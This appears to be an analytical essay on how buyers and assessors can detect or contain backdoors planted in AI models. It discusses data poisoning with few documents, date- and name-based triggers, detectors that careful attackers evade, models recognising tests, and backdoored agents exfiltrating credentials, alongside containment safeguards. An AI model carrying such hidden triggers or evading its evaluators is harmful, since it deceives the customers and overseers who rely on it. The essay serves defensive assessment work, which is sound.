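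Assessing an open-weight model mainly requires expertise and hardware. A model with 671 billion weights fills about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so running it takes a server with several high-end processors. With a closed model, the maker also risks a leak of the weights, its most valuable asset. The maker can reduce that risk by having the assessor work on the maker's machines, but then the assessor needs a way to confirm that customers receive the same file, such as a hash.

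An assessor with access to the training data and code can look for the cause of a behaviour. For instance, they could collect every training example that mentions Tibet and check whether DeepSeek had paired the word with flawed code. If the assessor can name a trigger, this kind of search nearly settles whether the data taught the model to respond to it.

Searching the training data works much less well for a trigger nobody has thought of. Suppose a maker trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to read it all. In the experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Software can search faster but has to be told what to look for. Makers also have reasons to withhold the data, which may contain private or copyrighted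 text and was often expensive to assemble.

The assessor still has to trust that the maker used the data and code it supplied. They could check this by repeating the training and comparing the results. DeepSeek has quoted a training cost of $5.6 million for V3. The three agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data taken from American models, but an assessor who already had the data would mainly have to pay for computing.

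Even an honest repeat of a training run seldom produces an identical file, because computers round as they calculate. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a large training run, many processors add numbers in an order that can vary, and the small differences accumulate. Unless the maker fixed the order of every calculation in advance, the hashes will differ even if nobody has tampered with anything.

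Witnessing the original run takes less compute than repeating it. In one possible arrangement, the maker divides the run into 1,000 intervals and records hashes of each interval's data and final checkpoint. The assessor later picks 20 intervals at random and recomputes them, which takes about 2% of the compute used for training. Rounding errors build up little within one interval, so the results should nearly match. If the maker departed from the declared procedure in 100 intervals, the assessor has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them, but the chance falls to 2% if the maker did so in only one.

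Repeating or witnessing the training can show that the maker used the declared data and procedure, but not that these are harmless. If the declared data includes 250 poisoned documents, the repeated run will probably produce a model with the same backdoor. An assessor therefore has to examine the data as well. The assessor should also supply the random numbers used in training, because a dishonest maker could otherwise rig them.

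### An illustration with invented rates

Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of clean models. These rates are invented, and nobody knows how common backdoors are. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. So 90 of the 585 flagged models have a backdoor, or about 15%. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, or about 0.1%.

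The effect of a clean result depends on a single ratio:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (share of backdoors missed ÷ share of clean models passed)

Here the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, so passing the test cuts the odds of a backdoor to about a tenth of their earlier value. If an attacker who has studied the detector plants backdoors that it catches only 10% of the time, the ratio becomes 0.90 ÷ 0.95, and a clean result lowers the odds by only about 5%.

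| Share of backdoors the detector catches | Chance of a backdoor after a flag | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.53% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.95% |

The middle row could describe a world in which half the backdoors come from careful planters and half from careless ones. The detector then misses 50 of the 100 backdoors, 45 of them from careful planters, so screening mostly removes the backdoors left by careless planters.

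Running the same detector again adds little, because a backdoor that evades it once will usually evade it again. A second detector that looks for something else can help more, unless the attacker can evade both with the same precautions. It will also add its own false alarms.

The chance of a backdoor before testing matters as much as the detector. If only one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, a flag from the 90% detector would raise the chance to just 0.2%. If a customer had good reason to think a particular supplier's model had a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, a clean result from the 10% detector would lower that to about 9.5%. A flag that is probably wrong can still be useful, because a company that learns an update has a 15% chance of containing a backdoor can keep the old version while it investigates.

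### The centre that examined Huawei's equipment

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, spent years examining equipment that Huawei, a Chinese company Britain did not fully trust, sold to British telecoms operators. The centre belonged to a firm whose indirect parent was Huawei, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). The government-led board reported each year on how much assurance the centre's work could provide. Auditors also checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. For the 2020 report, Ernst & Young found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

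The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its 2016 report that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its 2018 report, it could offer "only limited assurance" of this.

One reason was that the centre could not routinely show that the source code it held matched the software in British networks. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that a machine runs. The same code can produce different binaries if, for example, the compiler writes the current time into each one. The centre could therefore study a program closely without knowing whether operators were running it. Commsrisk lists this problem first in its account of the report. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, wanted every Huawei product in the country to have "repeatable builds", so that anyone compiling the same code would get the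 same binary. According to Capacity Media, the report also criticised Huawei's control of security-critical software from other suppliers, some of which was due to lose long-term support in 2020.

The board again gave only limited assurance in 2019 and 2020. Li and Soo reported that in 2019 it did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. According to Total Telecom, the board said in 2021 that Huawei had made considerable progress in some areas, but it found "no overall improvement" over three years in the quality of the company's software engineering and cybersecurity.

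"Limited assurance" describes what the inspectors could vouch for, not what Huawei had done. Assessors of AI models could use the same kind of verdict when the evidence doesn't show whether a product is safe or dangerous. But they would start from a weaker position than the British inspectors, who could read source code. Engineers can also make software builds repeatable with enough work, whereas the closest equivalent for weights is to train the whole model again.

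### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations used to make digital signatures. The designers set some of each curve's parameters by hashing a starting number called a seed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), and suspicion about the agency lasted for more than two decades.

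Hashing prevented the NSA from choosing a weak curve directly. But the agency could have tried a huge number of seeds and published one whose curve had a weakness that only the NSA knew about. Cryptographers examined the curves for 25 years and found no such weakness. Most of them trusted the curves, but inspection could not exclude a flaw that nobody outside the agency had discovered.

In October 2026 an internal Claude model worked out in under half an hour where the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from. Somebody had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tried its outputs in turn. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) gives the details and describes writing a separate program that confirmed them. For the widely used curve P-256, the clock time was 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the published seed was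 the 1,842nd candidate.

This tightly limits the NSA's choice of seeds. Valsorda allows for any second in 1997 and 1998, about 63 million in all, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after each. That makes about a billion possibilities, or 2^30. The best-known proposal for how the NSA might have rigged the curves needed 2^70, roughly a trillion times as many. With a billion tries, the NSA could expect to find a weak curve only if at least one in a billion were weak, and a flaw that common would have been much harder to keep secret.

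The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the designers published, and nobody knows why they skipped the others. Valsorda's allowance of 16 seeds is meant to cover this.

Provenance settled the matter because the procedure is short and anyone can rerun it on a home computer. The maker of a language model could likewise publish the seed for the random numbers used in training, for outsiders to check. That would rule out one of the cryptographic backdoors, which depends on rigged random numbers, but the maker would still have chosen trillions of tokens of training text. The case also shows that silence is not proof of guilt, since the NSA's failure to explain the seeds looked suspicious for more than 20 years and the explanation turned out to be mundane.

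### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Independent assessors have begun to get deeper access to closed models. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, had begun to receive much the same access as Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators are therefore to see the evidence and publish their own conclusions. Anthropic says they should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially.

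Five days later METR published a review that it had agreed to write under narrower terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written in August, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

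Anthropic had argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its maker did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and after seeing examples left out of the public version of the report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

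This verdict is unusually informative because a reader learns both the conclusion and how little supports it. It will also become outdated quickly, because it rests on what models can't yet do and so weakens with each more capable model.

The review says little about planted functions, which were not its main subject. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, but gives this claim less than a page in a section of more than sixty pages. It lists, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than expected. METR (2026) had raised the concern about test recognition in March, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage.

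In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, with much deeper access than the October review had. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that this had happened, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers had to take far more on trust than in the October review, where they could follow most of the argument even though the assessor had seen little.

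### The House committees' report

On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined the models' origin, data and training, how companies acquire them, and possible copying from American models. They reviewed documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings.

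The last of the five findings is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The experiments with planted backdoors support this for every maker's models, not only Chinese ones. Researchers hid behaviour in Llama and Claude as well as Qwen, and ordinary tests missed it. METR's reviewers said much the same about Anthropic's evidence on its own models. The finding is a good reason to distrust clean results in general, but it isn't evidence that Chinese models contain hidden functions. However, the report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't weigh everything the committees saw.

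The committees also draw on the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. In it, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training on those models' answers. The accusation doesn't bear on whether the companies planted anything in their own models. If it is correct, the Chinese models partly learned their behaviour from Claude, GPT and other American models.

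In their foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They argue that models will be harder to trace, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. This is a strong point, but the comparison is weaker on control after delivery, because operators of network equipment normally depend on the manufacturer for updates, while Alibaba can't reach a copy of Qwen that a customer has downloaded.

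The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" (an inventory of the components in an AI product) (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

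A bill of materials would help customers whatever country a model came from. Users of Cursor's Composer 2, for example, would learn that it is derived from Kimi K2.5. Systematic evaluation could measure weaknesses such as hijacking, but the committees' own finding implies that a Chinese model that passed might still contain hidden functions.

One objection to judging models by country is that Chinese models differ from one another. In Booz Allen's tests, Qwen3-Coder's code got much worse when it was for a US agency, while Kimi K2.5's did not. A ban also has drawbacks, as Uren (2026) argued in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Chinese open-weight models are cheap, companies can run them without sending data to anyone, and they are good at security work. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished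 in hours what would normally take days.

Supporters of the committees' approach can reasonably reply that if tests barely change the odds that a careful maker has planted a backdoor, a customer has to rely more on who the maker is and who can give it orders. The chairmen write that Chinese developers "answer to Beijing", and a government's power over a company is a legitimate reason to start from a figure higher than 1%. But that figure can't be calculated from past cases, because there is no publicly confirmed case of a maker planting a backdoor in a commercial language model, in China or anywhere else. Two careful people could start from very different figures, and today's tests would not bring them much closer together.

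### Procurement rules and contract terms

Some government rules exclude a supplier by name. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under FASCSA also targets one company.

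Such a rule is easy to apply to an app or a hosted service but harder to apply to derivative models. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, are retrained versions of Llama and Qwen, so an agency would have to decide which company's technology they count as. Excluding one supplier also provides no information about the models that agencies are still allowed to buy.

A buyer can instead use its contracts to require every vendor to name the base model and everyone who has trained it since, and to disclose any subject or type of customer for which the vendor has deliberately changed the model's behaviour. A dishonest vendor could sign a false statement, but the buyer would have a claim for breach of contract if the behaviour were discovered.

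A contract can require the vendor to provide a signed hash of each version, give a minimum period of notice before each update, and keep the old version available while the buyer tests the new one. Promises of notice are weak by themselves, as Facchini found with hosted models. A buyer that installs updates itself doesn't have to rely on such a promise, because nothing changes until its own staff approve the new version.

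### Safeguards that need no detection

A customer can also limit what a backdoor could do without knowing whether one exists. The most direct way is to block all outgoing connections from the machine that runs the model, except those to a short list of approved addresses. This would have stopped the agents built by Hu and colleagues from downloading their malicious script, and those built by Pallakonda and colleagues from uploading credentials to an unapproved server. The list needs care because the fake Llama model sent stolen passwords to Hugging Face, an address that many companies would approve. It is safer to download models on a separate machine, check them there and give the agent no access to Hugging Face.

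Tool permissions matter in the same way. An agent that summarises contracts needs to read files but doesn't need to run system commands. If one agent must read confidential files and another must browse the web, the customer can run them separately and control what passes between them. Sometimes the harness can keep secret data from the agent altogether. In the shopping experiment by Fogel and colleagues, ordinary software could have filled in the card number after the agent finished, so the agent would have had no number to send.

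Some actions, such as making a payment or deleting a database, are too risky to automate, and a person can approve them one at a time. The person should see the exact command, because the agents built by Pallakonda and colleagues did not mention the upload in their replies. Approval works poorly if the agent asks hundreds of times a day and people stop reading the requests.

The customer can also keep likely triggers away from the model. If a task doesn't depend on the date or the company's name, the harness can remove both from the prompt. This would have stopped the backdoors triggered by the year 2026 or by a company's name in a file path. It doesn't stop triggers that the customer has no reason to remove, and it makes the model less useful for work that depends on dates and names.

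Another option is to have a model from a different maker review the first one's work. A planted flaw would then have to get past the reviewer unnoticed or exploit a weakness that both models share. The two models should not be built on the same base model, and a customer can be sure of this only if both vendors disclose which one they used.

None of these limits prevents harm from a wrong answer that people trust. A law firm's model could misstate a deadline whenever a certain client's name came up, without using any tool or network connection. A lawyer who checks the deadline against the contract will catch the error, whether somebody planted it or the model got the date wrong.
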